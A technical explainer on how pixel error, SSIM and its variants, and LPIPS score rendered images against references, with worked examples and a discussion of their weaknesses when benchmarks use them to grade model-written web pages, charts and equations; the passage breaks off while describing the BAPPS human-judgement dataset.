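# Scoring generated images with SSIM and LPIPS: what the metrics measure and where they mislead

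## What does it mean to score a generated image against a reference?

SSIM (structural similarity index) and LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) each compare an image with a reference, the target image, and return one number meant to reflect how alike the two look to a person. SSIM compares simple statistics of small patches and gives 1 for identical images. LPIPS measures the distance between the two images' features inside a neural network, so identical images score 0. Engineers developed and tested both metrics mostly on photographs, to measure how visibly compression, blur or noise had damaged them.

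Researchers now also apply SSIM and LPIPS to code-rendered output, such as web pages, charts, equations, diagrams and icons. A language model writes the code, and a program such as a web browser or the typesetting system TeX draws the image from it. For example, *1D-Bench* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives models the design of an online-shopping screen, asks for working code, and scores the result mainly by LPIPS, with SSIM as a secondary metric.

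### From screenshot to score

A benchmark might include a small personal home page with a heading, a photograph and two columns of text. A researcher opens the page in a browser and saves a screenshot, which becomes the reference image. A test program sends the screenshot to a vision-language model (a language model that accepts images as well as text) with a prompt to write source code for a page that looks the same. The model returns HTML, and perhaps a style sheet. The program loads this code in a browser and saves a second screenshot at the same window size. A metric compares the two screenshots and returns a number, say 0.83. The model's score on the benchmark is the average of these numbers over a few hundred pages.

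Roberts, Lee and colleagues (2024) use this method, which they call round-trip evaluation, in *Image2Struct*, a benchmark of 2,400 items. A model converts an image to code, which is then rendered as a new image. The benchmark has 900 web pages, 1,200 items from scientific papers (equations, tables, algorithms and plots), and 300 snippets of sheet music. A browser renders the web pages, TeX the scientific material, and LilyPond the music. The browser window measures 1920 by 1080 pixels and the script never scrolls, so anything further down a page isn't scored. The team used only material uploaded in January and February 2024, to lower the chance that it was in a model's training data. Five metrics, including SSIM and LPIPS, compare each rendered image with the original. All are rescaled so that 1 means identical.

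Some code never produces an image. Roberts and colleagues score such attempts as zero, which makes a large difference because even GPT-4o, the best model in their 2024 test, wrote code that rendered for 98% of the web pages but only 49% of the music. In 1D-Bench, Xu and colleagues average the similarity over successful renders and multiply it by the render success rate, the share of outputs that yield an image. This is equivalent to scoring failures as zero. Leaving out failed renders can be badly misleading. In the version of their test that allows several rounds of editing, GLM-4.6V had an average similarity of 77.0, not far behind the leaders, but its final score was 5.2 because only 6.8% of its projects rendered.

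The program compares images instead of comparing the model's code with the original code, mainly because many programs draw the same picture. Roberts and colleagues show two LaTeX files that both typeset the binomial theorem. One writes the formula directly, and the other first defines its own commands for the sum, the coefficient and the powers. Their edit similarity, a measure of how few single-character changes turn one text into the other, is 0.46 on a scale where 1 means identical text, so a comparison of code would mark down a perfect answer. It could also score a bad answer too high, because a minor difference in code can change the drawn page a great deal, as *Design2Code* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out.

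Scoring against a reference image is also practical because many pictures come without source code. The sheet music in Image2Struct has none, for example. *Vision2Code* (Periasami, Wang and Dhingra, 2026) could use 15 existing image collections, from charts to circuit diagrams, because its method needs only the image.

A low score after the round trip does not show whether the model misread the picture or read it correctly and then wrote poor LilyPond, as Roberts and colleagues acknowledge. A still screenshot also leaves out everything a page does when someone uses it. Newer benchmarks capture more of this. *RefCraft* (2026) uses a script to scroll, hover, click and type before taking screenshots, and *AnimWeb-Bench* (Zhang and Li, 2026) records animated pages as video and compares matching frames. Both still rely largely on pictures of the rendered page.

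### Pixel error

A measure that scores an image by comparing it with a reference is a full-reference metric. (A no-reference metric has only the one image to go on, as when a phone flags a photograph as too blurry to keep.) The simplest full-reference metrics subtract one image from the other, pixel by pixel. Write $x_i$ and $y_i$ for the values of pixel $i$ in the two images, each from 0 to 255, and $N$ for the number of pixels. The mean absolute error and the mean squared error are

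$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |x_i - y_i|, \qquad \text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (x_i - y_i)^2 .$$

Squaring makes large errors count for more. If four pixels are each off by 10, the MAE is 10 and the MSE is 100. If one pixel is off by 40 and the other three are exact, the MAE is still 10 but the MSE is 400.

Papers usually convert MSE into the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels:

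$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{L^2}{\text{MSE}},$$

where $L$ is the largest possible pixel value, here 255. An MSE of 300 gives a PSNR of about 23.4 dB, and identical images give infinity. Higher is better, but the conversion adds no information. As the textbook chapter *Image metrics* explains, PSNR puts any set of images in exactly the order that MSE does, and so has all the same weaknesses.

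Pixel error takes very little compute, has no settings to choose, and is smooth, which makes it easy to minimise. It is enough for some tasks. For example, Zhang and Li use a similarity based on mean absolute difference to find the moments when an animated page has stopped moving, because they only need to detect whether anything moved.

Mean squared error (MSE) is a poor stand-in for human judgement. *Mean Squared Error* (Wang and Bovik, 2009) compares a photograph of Einstein with eleven altered versions. Six had nearly the same MSE, between 306 and 313, though one was only a little brighter and others had obvious noise, blur or compression blocks. The other five were slightly shifted, rotated or rescaled. They looked almost as good as the original, but their MSE was between 577 and 873, about two to three times that of the visibly degraded versions.

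Wang and Bovik attribute the problems with MSE to assumptions built into its formula. Shuffling the pixels of both images in the same way leaves the MSE unchanged, although the arrangement of pixels is what makes a picture. The formula also ignores the sign of each error. Adding a constant to every pixel only brightens the image, while randomly adding or subtracting that constant covers it in grain, but the MSE is the same in both cases. The formula ignores how the error relates to the image, so noise on a smooth cheek counts the same as noise hidden in a patterned cloth. It also gives every pixel equal weight.

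For rendered code, position is probably the worst of these problems, since one extra line in a heading pushes everything below it down the page. Image2Struct defines "pixel similarity" as the share of pixels that match to within 2%, leaving out the most common colour, which is usually the background. In one example, GPT-4o and a weaker model, IDEFICS2, both scored 0.000 on a physics equation, although GPT-4o reproduced it correctly except for a single space and IDEFICS2 returned little more than the digit 4.

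### Copy, content and quality

Suppose the home page from the example scores 0.83. That number may be used to measure three separate things: how closely the output copies the reference, whether it conveys the same content, and whether it is good.

A generated image can closely match its reference and still get the content wrong. A bar chart with one wrong digit on the axis is an almost perfect copy, while a chart with the right content in a new font and a different shade of blue is a poor one. Periasami and colleagues say they want the plotted values, labels, connections and layout to be preserved, rather than an exact pixel match. They therefore use a model judge, which is a vision-language model instructed to rate the image in place of a person. They also cap the total score when either of the two most important aspects falls below a threshold, so that a faithful background cannot make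 up for reversed arrows.

Duanmu, Wang and colleagues (2021) note in *Quantifying Visual Image Quality* that likeness to a reference amounts to quality only if the reference is perfect. When it is not, people may notice a change and prefer it. In Design2Code, Si and colleagues showed raters 100 web pages beside versions that GPT-4V, a 2023 model, had written from the screenshots. The raters judged 49% of the versions close enough to replace the original and 64% better designed than it. They therefore judged at least 15 versions better designed but not close enough to replace the original, and a full-reference metric can only count such improvements as errors.

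Most of these benchmarks are meant to measure visual correspondence, the degree to which people judge that an output shows the same content as the reference, in the same arrangement and style. This is stricter than matching content alone but looser than requiring an exact copy, and it doesn't include image quality.

### Testing a metric against people

To find out whether a metric tracks human judgement, researchers compare its scores with people's judgements. They can ask several people to rate each image, often from 1 to 5, and average the ratings into a mean opinion score. Another method is the two-alternative forced choice, in which a person looks at two candidates and says which is closer to the reference. Choices are easier to make consistently than ratings, but each one carries less information. Si and colleagues showed every pair to five people and recorded a win only if at least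 three agreed, and a tie otherwise. The results also depend on how the question is worded and what people look at when they answer it. In that study, people's choice of the "more similar" page depended much more on layout, colour and missing elements than on the accuracy of the text.

With ratings in hand, the usual statistic is a correlation, from −1 to 1. Pearson's coefficient asks how well a straight line fits the two sets of scores. Rank correlation asks only whether they put the images in the same order, which suits metrics whose units mean little to anyone. For $n$ images without ties, Spearman's version is

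$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of image $i$. *CLPIPS* (2026) applies this formula to a person's ordering of generated images and a metric's ordering of the same images. Here is an invented case with five attempts at the home page, where rank 1 is closest to the reference.

| Attempt | People | Metric P | Metric Q |
|---|---|---|---|
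| A: near-exact copy | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B: wrong font | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| C: footer missing | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| D: columns collapsed | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| E: blank page | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Metric P swaps two pairs of neighbours. Four of its ranks are off by one, so the squared differences add up to 4 and $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$. Metric Q has A to D in perfect order but puts the blank page first. Its squared differences are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16, which add up to 20, and $\rho$ is exactly 0. Scored as forced choices, P agrees with people on 8 of the 10 possible pairs and Q on 6, where guessing would get 5. Five images are also far too few to prove anything: of the 120 possible orderings, 8 reach 0.8 or better, so a random order would do as well as P about one time in fifteen. (LPIPS is a distance, so its sign has to be flipped before any of this.)

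People do not agree perfectly, and this limits what a metric can achieve. In *LongWebBench* (2026), three raters judged how faithfully models had rebuilt long web pages, and the correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.78 to 0.85. Agreement on looks alone seems harder to get. When professional designers rated interfaces for *AUV-Bench* (2026), their agreement on consistency of visual style was 0.366 by Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two statistics are not directly comparable, but the gap is wide.

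The agreement between raters is only a rough ceiling on how well a metric can agree with them. In *ProductWebGen* (2026), which had 20 web-design experts rate samples, some automatic metrics agreed with the experts more than the experts agreed with each other. This does not necessarily mean the metrics were better judges than people. Suppose two raters share the same opinion but each adds some random error, and their marks correlate at 0.8. A metric that matched the shared opinion exactly would correlate with either rater at $\sqrt{0.8}$, or about 0.89, because only the rater's marks would contain error. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) makes the same point about text, that noise in human labels keeps even an ideal metric from reaching a perfect correlation. Averaging the marks of more raters reduces this noise and raises the limit.

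A reported correlation also depends on what the researchers ranked. Suppose $m$ models each attempt the same $n$ reference images. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026), a study of story completion, sets out the two usual calculations:

$$r_{\text{sample}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C(X_i, Y_i), \qquad r_{\text{system}} = C(\bar{X}, \bar{Y}).$$

Here $X_i$ and $Y_i$ are the human and metric scores of the $m$ attempts at item $i$, $C$ is any correlation coefficient, and the bars denote each model's average over all items. The sample-level correlation measures how well the metric picks the better of several attempts at one page, while the system-level correlation measures how well it ranks the models.

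Ranking models by their average scores is usually much easier than judging single images, because random errors on single items cancel in the average. Errors that consistently favour one model's habits do not cancel. A well-known example from machine translation is BLEU, a score that counts overlapping words and phrases. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) reports that BLEU's correlation with human judgments was above 0.9 when it ranked systems that translate into English, but below 0.5 on single sentences. One explanation the paper gives is that a metric may catch bad output without being able to tell average output from good.

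System-level correlations can also make a metric look more reliable than it is. Almost any metric will rank very weak models last, so including them in the test raises the correlation. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, recalculated the correlation between human judgments and ROUGE, a word-overlap score for summaries, using only pairs of systems with similar ROUGE scores. It fell to nearly 0. Image metrics may behave differently, but the same concern applies to leaderboards for rendered code, where the top models can score close together. In the multi-round test of 1D-Bench, the top three scored 80.4, 79.5 and 79.1.

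## How does SSIM turn two images into a number?

Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, designed SSIM to distinguish between images with similar MSE, such as a slightly brightened copy of a photograph and a blurred one. They assumed that human vision is adapted to extract the structure of a scene, so a measure of lost structure should roughly predict how bad an image looks. Turning down a lamp darkens a chair without changing the chair, so they separated brightness and contrast from the rest of the pattern, which they called structure. Duanmu and colleagues add a practical test, which is whether simple arithmetic on the pixel values can restore the original. It can if the copy was brightened or contrast-stretched, but not if it was blurred.

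Wang and colleagues first showed this on a photograph of boats, altered in five ways that each gave an MSE of 210. Mean SSIM was 0.990 for a brightness change and 0.917 for stretched contrast, but 0.775 for scattered black and white dots, 0.705 for blur and 0.695 for heavy JPEG compression. They also took a noisy version of the picture, with a mean SSIM of 0.30, and adjusted its pixels step by step to raise or lower the score while holding the MSE at 2,500. The highest-scoring image they found reached 0.93 and kept the local structure of the original. The lowest-scoring image had a score of −0.54, and its light and dark areas were swapped in places.

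Wang and colleagues' main test used 344 compressed versions of 29 colour photographs, made with JPEG and its successor JPEG2000. Between 13 and 25 people, mostly male college students, rated each version on a scale from "Bad" to "Excellent". The rank correlation with the average ratings was 0.963 for SSIM, 0.947 for the Sarnoff model (a commercial simulation of the early stages of human vision) and 0.901 for PSNR. SSIM's result is more impressive because they had not trained it on any ratings. But the test covered only damage from two compression methods, which PSNR already ranked well. They later reported rank correlations between 0.77 and 0.95 for six collections of rated photographs on their project page, *The SSIM Index for Image Quality Assessment*.

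### Three comparisons

SSIM compares a small patch $x$ of the reference image with the patch $y$ at the same place in the other image. Write $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ for the mean pixel values of the patches, $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ for their standard deviations, and $\sigma_{xy}$ for their covariance, which is positive when the two patches get lighter and darker in the same places. The luminance, contrast and structure terms are

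$$l = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1}{\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1}, \qquad c = \frac{2\sigma_x\sigma_y + C_2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2}, \qquad s = \frac{\sigma_{xy} + C_3}{\sigma_x\sigma_y + C_3}.$$

SSIM is the product of the three. With $C_3$ set to half of $C_2$, as is usual, the product simplifies to

$$\text{SSIM} = l \cdot \frac{2\sigma_{xy} + C_2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2} .$$

The constants are $C_1 = (0.01L)^2$ and $C_2 = (0.03L)^2$, where $L$ is the range of pixel values. For $L = 255$, they are about 6.5 and 58.5. They keep the fractions stable when a patch is nearly black or nearly flat. Wang and colleagues call the factors 0.01 and 0.03 "somewhat arbitrary" and found that changing them had little effect on their results. Omitting the constants had a large effect. The universal quality index, an earlier version of the index without them, had a rank correlation of only 0.863 on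 the same photographs, below PSNR. Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to its instability in nearly flat regions.

In this invented example, each patch has four equally weighted pixels. The reference patch has the values 100, 100, 140, 140, an edge between a darker and a lighter area. All three altered versions have an MSE of 400.

| Altered patch | Change | Luminance | Contrast | Structure | SSIM |
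|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120, 120, 160, 160 | every pixel 20 levels brighter | 0.988 | 1 | 1 | 0.988 |
| 120, 80, 160, 120 | pixels alternately 20 up and 20 down | 1 | 0.945 | 0.722 | 0.682 |
| 120, 120, 120, 120 | edge erased | 1 | 0.128 | 1 | 0.128 |

In the last row, the structure term is 1 even though the edge is gone, and only the contrast term reflects the loss. This happens because $\sigma_{xy}$ and $\sigma_x\sigma_y$ are both zero when one patch is flat, so the structure term reduces to $C_3/C_3 = 1$.

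Each term is insensitive to many differences between patches. The luminance term depends only on average pixel values, so it is 1 for two different words with the same amount of ink in the patch. The contrast term depends only on the spread of pixel values, so it is 1 for a black-and-white checkerboard and its negative. The structure term is essentially a correlation coefficient, so apart from the effect of $C_3$, brightening a patch or stretching its contrast doesn't change it.

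SSIM is also closer to MSE than its name suggests. If the two patches have the same mean, a little algebra gives

$$1 - \text{SSIM} = \frac{\text{MSE}}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2},$$

where the MSE is that of the patch. In the second row of the table this is 400/1258.5, or 0.318. SSIM thus divides the squared error by the amount of detail in the patch, and the same error costs less in a patterned cloth than on a smooth cheek. *Understanding SSIM* (2020), a critical analysis of the index, cites earlier work in which SSIM without its constants tracked local MSE very closely ($R^2$ between 0.93 and 1). It takes this as a reason to doubt that SSIM is based on perception at all. But people do find errors harder to see in busy areas, and the division is a crude way to allow for that.

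### From patches to one score

Wang and colleagues compute the means, variances and covariance in an 11-by-11-pixel window that moves across the image one pixel at a time. The weights follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels, so about 83% of the weight falls on the central 5 by 5 pixels. The earlier index used an unweighted 8-by-8 square, which left blocky patterns in the map of local scores. The Gaussian window produces a smooth map that shows where the two images differ.

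The usual single figure is mean SSIM, the plain average over all $M$ window positions:

$$\text{MSSIM} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \text{SSIM}(x_j, y_j).$$

A screenshot of 1920 by 1080 pixels has about 2.04 million positions where the window fits. A missing button of 100 by 30 pixels affects 4,400 of them. Even if all 4,400 scored zero, the mean would fall by only about 0.002. Wang and colleagues point out that one could give important regions more weight, but they used equal weights, and so does the standard definition. With equal weights, blank background also dominates the average on a mostly white page.

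### Ten grey levels in the dark

In a flat patch all pixels are equal. For two flat patches the contrast and structure terms are both 1, so SSIM is just the luminance term, which can also be written as

$$l = 1 - \frac{(\mu_x - \mu_y)^2}{\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1}.$$

Black (level 0) and a very dark grey (level 10) have a squared difference of 100 and a denominator of 106.5, so their SSIM is about 0.06. Level 245 and white (level 255) have the same squared difference, but the denominator is about 125,057, so their SSIM is 0.999. Even level 200, which is obviously grey, scores 0.97 against white. A patch would have to be almost black, at about level 8, to score as low as 0.06 against white.

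Wang and colleagues defend the luminance term with Weber's law, under which the smallest change in brightness a person can notice is roughly proportional to the background brightness. If $\mu_y = (1+R)\mu_x$ and $C_1$ is small enough to neglect, then $l$ depends only on the relative change $R$. A 10% change gives 0.995 whether the patch is mid-grey or white. *Understanding SSIM* objects that Weber's law applies to something seen against a background in the same image, while SSIM compares two separate images. The scores near black support the objection. Black against level 2 scores about 0.62, although the two are hard to tell apart on a screen. Black against level 26 scores about 0.01, and the levels above that, about 90% of the grey scale, score even closer to zero.

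This matters for web pages with a dark theme. Suppose the reference page has a pure black background and the output is perfect except that its background is level 18, a very dark grey. Every empty window scores 0.02. On a white page, a background that is 18 levels too dark scores 0.997. A benchmark with both kinds of page would therefore penalise the same size of error heavily on black pages and hardly at all on white ones. The penalty shrinks quickly as the backgrounds get lighter. With a difference of 10 levels, 18 and 28 score 0.91, while 30 and 40 score 0.96. Many dark designs use dark grey instead of pure black, so the penalty for them is milder, though still much larger than on a white page.

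*Understanding SSIM* shows an example of this with real content, a picture of the moon in a dark sky. In the altered version, the moon's surface is clearly brighter or darker than in the original, and the sky contains a line of text so dark that most people would struggle to see it. SSIM assigns a larger error to the text than to the moon.

### Colour, negative scores and faint detail

SSIM is defined for a single channel, so software commonly converts colour images to grey first. The standard conversion adds together about 0.30 of the red value, 0.59 of the green and 0.11 of the blue. Pure red (255, 0, 0) and a medium green (0, 130, 0) both come out at grey level 76. If a model draws a red warning button in that green but matches the reference everywhere else, SSIM on the grey versions is exactly 1. A chart with two such colours swapped can also get a perfect score.

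*Understanding SSIM* reduces the red, green or blue in plain colour patches until the score drops to about 0.99. By then the differences are plainly visible, and the paper advises against using SSIM on colour images. Wang and colleagues tested SSIM on brightness alone in 2004. Adding the colour channels made no significant difference in that test, but they warned against assuming the same in general. Compression rarely turns a red object green, but a language model writing a style sheet can easily choose the wrong colour. One alternative is to score brightness and two colour channels separately and combine them with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. This detects a button of the wrong colour, but colour makes up only a fifth of the score.

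SSIM can be negative, although people often describe it as running from 0 to 1. The lowest values of its three terms are 0.0001 for luminance, 0.0036 for contrast and −0.9964 for structure. A checkerboard of single black and white pixels gets the lowest structure value when compared with a copy that has black and white swapped, and the lowest contrast value when compared with a plain mid-grey image. On a fine enough screen, a person may not be able to tell the three images apart.

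Less contrived images produce negative scores too. *Understanding SSIM* compares a smooth ramp from black to white with its mirror image, at several sizes. The structure term is 0.86 when the ramp is 256 pixels wide, −0.10 at 64 pixels and −0.90 at 16. The small ramp gets the lowest score, even though its error would probably be less noticeable than the big ramp's if it were part of a larger picture. The scores vary with width because of the constant $C_3 = 29.3$. The ramp and its mirror image slope in opposite directions, so they are perfectly anti-correlated within any window. On the widest ramp, neighbouring pixels differ by only about one level, which gives a variance of about 2.25 inside the window. This is small compared with $C_3$, so the term comes to $(-2.25 + 29.3)/(2.25 + 29.3) = 0.86$. On the steepest ramp, the variance is in the hundreds and the constant has little effect.

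Negative values also cause a computational problem. The general definition of SSIM raises each of the three terms to a power, so that users can adjust each term's importance. A negative number raised to a fractional power is not a real number, and a program will typically return an error value. The usual formula avoids this problem because its powers are all 1, but some variants, including multi-scale SSIM, use fractional powers.

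*MicroSSIM* (Ashesh, Deschamps and Jug, 2024) describes a related weakness called saturation. Every term has the form $(a + C)/(b + C)$, so when $C$ is much larger than $a$ and $b$, the result is close to 1 however different the images are. The paper reports this in microscope images, where a few very bright pixels widen the range $L$ and so increase the constants, while most of the image stays dim. A microscope image compared with random noise scored far higher than an ordinary photograph compared with the same kind of noise, although both should score about 0.

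The same arithmetic applies to faint detail on a web page. Suppose a pale background pattern has a standard deviation of 3 grey levels and the model leaves it out. The contrast term is then $58.5/(9 + 58.5)$, or 0.87. Erasing black text with a standard deviation of 80 would give 0.01. The small penalty for losing the pattern may be reasonable, since people might not notice the loss, but which details count as faint depends on a constant that wasn't chosen for web pages.

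*Understanding SSIM* concludes that the index is a statistical measure and does not model human vision. It finds no scientific support for the idea that a correlation coefficient matches what people perceive as structure, and it points out that the 2002 paper on the universal quality index explicitly disclaimed any model of the visual system. However, the evidence in *Understanding SSIM* on what people see is fairly informal, consisting of observations on one calibrated monitor without ratings from a panel. The examples show that SSIM can go badly wrong on particular images, but not how often, and they do not refute the 2004 correlations.

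### Where SSIM works well

Computing SSIM takes only local averages and a few multiplications, with no neural network or training data. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues, 2021) lists three convenient properties of SSIM: swapping the two images does not change the score, the score always lies between −1 and 1, and it reaches 1 only when the images are identical. If the images are converted to grey first, only the grey versions need to be identical. The upper limit of MSE, by contrast, depends on the range of pixel values.

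Unlike a true distance, $1 - \text{SSIM}$ violates the triangle inequality, which requires that the distance from A to C never exceed the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. For flat patches at levels 0, 2 and 4, $1 - \text{SSIM}$ is 0.38 between 0 and 2, 0.15 between 2 and 4, and 0.71 between 0 and 4. Brunet, Vrscay and Wang (2012), in *On the Mathematical Properties of the Structural Similarity Index*, proved that $\sqrt{1-l}$ and $\sqrt{1-cs}$ satisfy the inequality, and built proper distances from them. The violation matters to people who design optimisation methods, but it doesn't affect the ranking of outputs against one reference.

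SSIM is best suited to compression. Venkataramanan and colleagues report that streaming and social media companies use SSIM and its multi-scale version to control the encoding of many billions of pictures and videos a year. An engineer compares many encodings of one source video to find the smallest file that still looks good. The encodings all show the same content in the same position, and their errors are mostly blur, blocks and lost texture.

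Such errors also usually avoid the luminance term's worst behaviour. Brunet and colleagues point out that noise, blur and compression leave the local mean nearly unchanged, so the luminance term stays close to 1 and the contrast and structure terms mostly determine the score. *Understanding SSIM* includes an exception, a heavily compressed JPEG photograph in which a slight change of grey in the dark areas affects the score more than severe damage to the detailed ones. But a model that writes a web page can pick the wrong background and change the mean of a million windows. The 2004 photographs contained no errors of that kind, so the high correlations on them are little evidence of how SSIM handles it.

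The approach also compares well with newer formulas. Duanmu and colleagues cite a broad comparison on public collections of rated photographs in which nearly all the best single full-reference metrics were variants of SSIM.

### Multi-scale and complex-wavelet SSIM

How visible a detail is depends on the screen and on how far away the viewer sits, but ordinary SSIM works at only one size. Wang, Simoncelli and Bovik, in *Multi-Scale Structural Similarity for Image Quality Assessment*, therefore compute it at five sizes. They blur both images slightly, halve their width and height, and repeat this four times. At the smallest size, an 11-pixel window covers 176 pixels of the original. They calculate contrast and structure at all five sizes but luminance only at the smallest, and multiply the results:

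$$\text{MS-SSIM} = l_5^{\,w_5}\prod_{j=1}^{5}(c_j s_j)^{w_j}, \qquad w = (0.0448,\ 0.2856,\ 0.3001,\ 0.2363,\ 0.1333).$$

The weights come from an experiment with eight people, one of them an author. For each of ten small pictures, they viewed versions damaged at only one of the five sizes and picked one version from each size so that all five looked equally bad. The finest detail got very little weight. If $c_1 s_1$ falls to 0.5 at full size, the total drops by only 3%, while the same fall at the middle size lowers it by 19%. On the 344 compressed photographs, the rank correlation was 0.966, against 0.945 for SSIM at full size and 0.959 at half size. Halving the images first therefore accounts for most of the gain over full size. Wang and colleagues also did this in their 2004 test, but some software leaves it out.

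The weights may suit web pages less well than photographs. The strokes of small text are often only a pixel or two wide, and some differences between letters are visible only at full size, where the weight is lowest.

Complex-wavelet SSIM is designed to tolerate small movements. *Complex Wavelet Structural Similarity* (Sampat, Wang and colleagues, 2009) calls sensitivity to shifts, rotation and changes of size the major drawback of SSIM. *Translation Insensitive Image Similarity in Complex Wavelet Domain* (Wang and Simoncelli, 2005) reports that a copy of an Einstein photograph shifted slightly to the right had an SSIM of 0.404, well below the 0.580 of a visibly damaged JPEG copy.

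Their solution was to compare wavelet coefficients in place of pixels. A wavelet filter measures how strongly a small area contains stripes of a certain width and direction. Its output is a complex number, whose magnitude gives the strength of the stripes and whose phase, an angle, gives their position. When a picture moves slightly, all the phases in a small area turn by about the same angle. For coefficients $c_{x,i}$ and $c_{y,i}$ from the same area of the two images, the index is

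$$\text{CW-SSIM} = \frac{2\left|\sum_i c_{x,i}\,c_{y,i}^{*}\right| + K}{\sum_i |c_{x,i}|^2 + \sum_i |c_{y,i}|^2 + K},$$

where $K$ is a small constant and the star marks the complex conjugate, which reverses the sign of the phase. Each product in the top line therefore keeps only the difference between two phases. If that difference is the same throughout the area, the products add up fully, and taking the absolute value then discards the common angle.

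With this index, the shifted Einstein scored 0.933 and the JPEG copy 0.633, which is the order a person would choose. Wang and Simoncelli also shifted, scaled, rotated and blurred ten printed digits to make 2,430 test images, then used each metric to match every test image to the most similar original. Complex-wavelet SSIM matched 97.7% of them correctly, while MSE and SSIM each matched fewer than 60%.

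Wang and Simoncelli acknowledge that the method works only when the movement is small compared with the wavelet filter. It could tolerate a heading that sits a pixel too low, but probably not a paragraph pushed down the page by an extra line of text. Not everyone wants this tolerance. *Understanding SSIM* points out that a game designer usually wants each edge exactly where the design puts it.

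## How does LPIPS turn two images into a number?

LPIPS compares the outputs of filters that a neural network learned while training to recognise objects in photographs, whereas complex-wavelet SSIM uses filters designed by hand. By 2018, engineers were already using distances like this, called perceptual losses, to train networks that sharpen or restyle pictures. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) measured how well such distances match human judgement. They collected 484,000 judgements of similarity, tested many networks on them, and used part of the data to adjust the distance, which produced LPIPS.

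### From activations to a distance

An image classifier is a network that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "teapot". The classifiers inside LPIPS learned to do this from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. They process a picture in layers, each of which applies dozens or hundreds of filters, known as channels, at every point of a grid over the picture. Each filter returns a number, called its activation, which is high where the picture contains the pattern that the filter detects. Early layers detect simple edges and patches of colour, while later layers, which have coarser grids, detect textures and parts of objects.

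LPIPS discards the label and uses only the activations. The program goes through these steps:

1. Pass both images through the same network and record the activations at several layers.
2. At each grid position, treat the activations of all channels as one vector and divide it by its length, so that every vector has length 1.
3. Subtract one image's vector from the other's.
4. Multiply the difference in each channel by that channel's weight.
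5. Square the results and add them up over the channels.
6. Average over all positions in the layer, then add up the layers.

As a formula, this is

$$d(x,x_0) = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{i,j} \left\| w_l \odot \left(\hat{y}^{\,l}_{ij} - \hat{y}^{\,l}_{0ij}\right)\right\|_2^2 ,$$

where $x$ is the reference and $x_0$ the other image, $\hat{y}^{\,l}_{ij}$ and $\hat{y}^{\,l}_{0ij}$ are their normalised vectors at position $(i,j)$ of layer $l$, $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the height and width of the grid, $w_l$ holds the channel weights, and $\odot$ means multiplying channel by channel.

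An invented example has one layer with two channels and a single position. The reference image produces the activations (3, 4). This vector has length 5, so normalizing it to unit length gives (0.6, 0.8).

| Other image's activations | After normalising | Distance with weights 1 and 1 | Distance with weights 1 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 8) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0 |
| (4, 3) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.08 | 0.05 |
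| (5, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.32 |

In the middle row, the normalised activations differ by 0.2 in each channel. With equal weights, the squared differences add up to 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. Halving the second difference before squaring gives 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. The top row has a distance of 0 even though both activations doubled, because normalising keeps only their proportions. With equal weights, the distance at each position is $2(1-\cos\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors, so Zhang and colleagues call this version cosine distance.

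A real layer has many positions, and each counts equally, as each window does in mean SSIM. If the mismatch in the middle row occurred at one position out of 100 and the others matched, the layer would add only 0.0005 to the weighted score. LPIPS also compares each position only with the same position in the other image, and small shifts can still distort the score, as can deliberate tampering with pixels.

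### Learning the weights

Zhang and colleagues kept the classifier fixed and learned only the channel weights, 1,152 for the AlexNet classifier and 1,472 for VGG. Each training example consisted of a reference patch, two altered versions of it, and two people's choices of the closer version. The team computed the distance from the reference to each version and fed both distances into a small extra network that predicted the choice. They then adjusted the weights to improve the prediction, using a target of 0.5 when the two people disagreed. The finished metric doesn't use the extra network.

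The weights cannot be negative, because a larger difference in a feature should never reduce the distance between two images. Squaring would cancel a minus sign in the formula above, but the constraint matters in the released software, which multiplies by the weight after squaring. In the AlexNet version, about half of the weights ended up at zero, including 80% of those in the first layer, which has the finest grid, and 28% of those in the fifth.

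### Half a million judgements of small patches

The dataset, BAPPS (Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity), consists of 64 by 64 pixel patches, mostly from photographs. Zhang and colleagues distorted many of them with 20 standard operations, including blur, noise, JPEG compression, colour changes, shifts and warps, and with 308 sequences of such operations. To imitate the flaws that learned image processing tends to introduce, they also passed patches through 96 briefly trained neural networks with varied designs.

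The test set also includes the outputs of real algorithms for four tasks: enlarging a picture while filling in detail (super-resolution), creating in-between video frames, removing blur from video, and colouring black-and-white pictures. These outputs are a harder test than the artificial distortions because LPIPS learned its weights only from those distortions.

In the main task, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, saw a reference patch and two altered versions and chose the version that looked more like the reference. This two-alternative forced choice took them about three seconds on average. The training set has 151,400 of these triplets with two judgements each, and the test sets have 36,300 with five each. Some triplets had an obvious answer, to check that workers were paying attention, and about 90% of workers got at least 14 of 15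 right.

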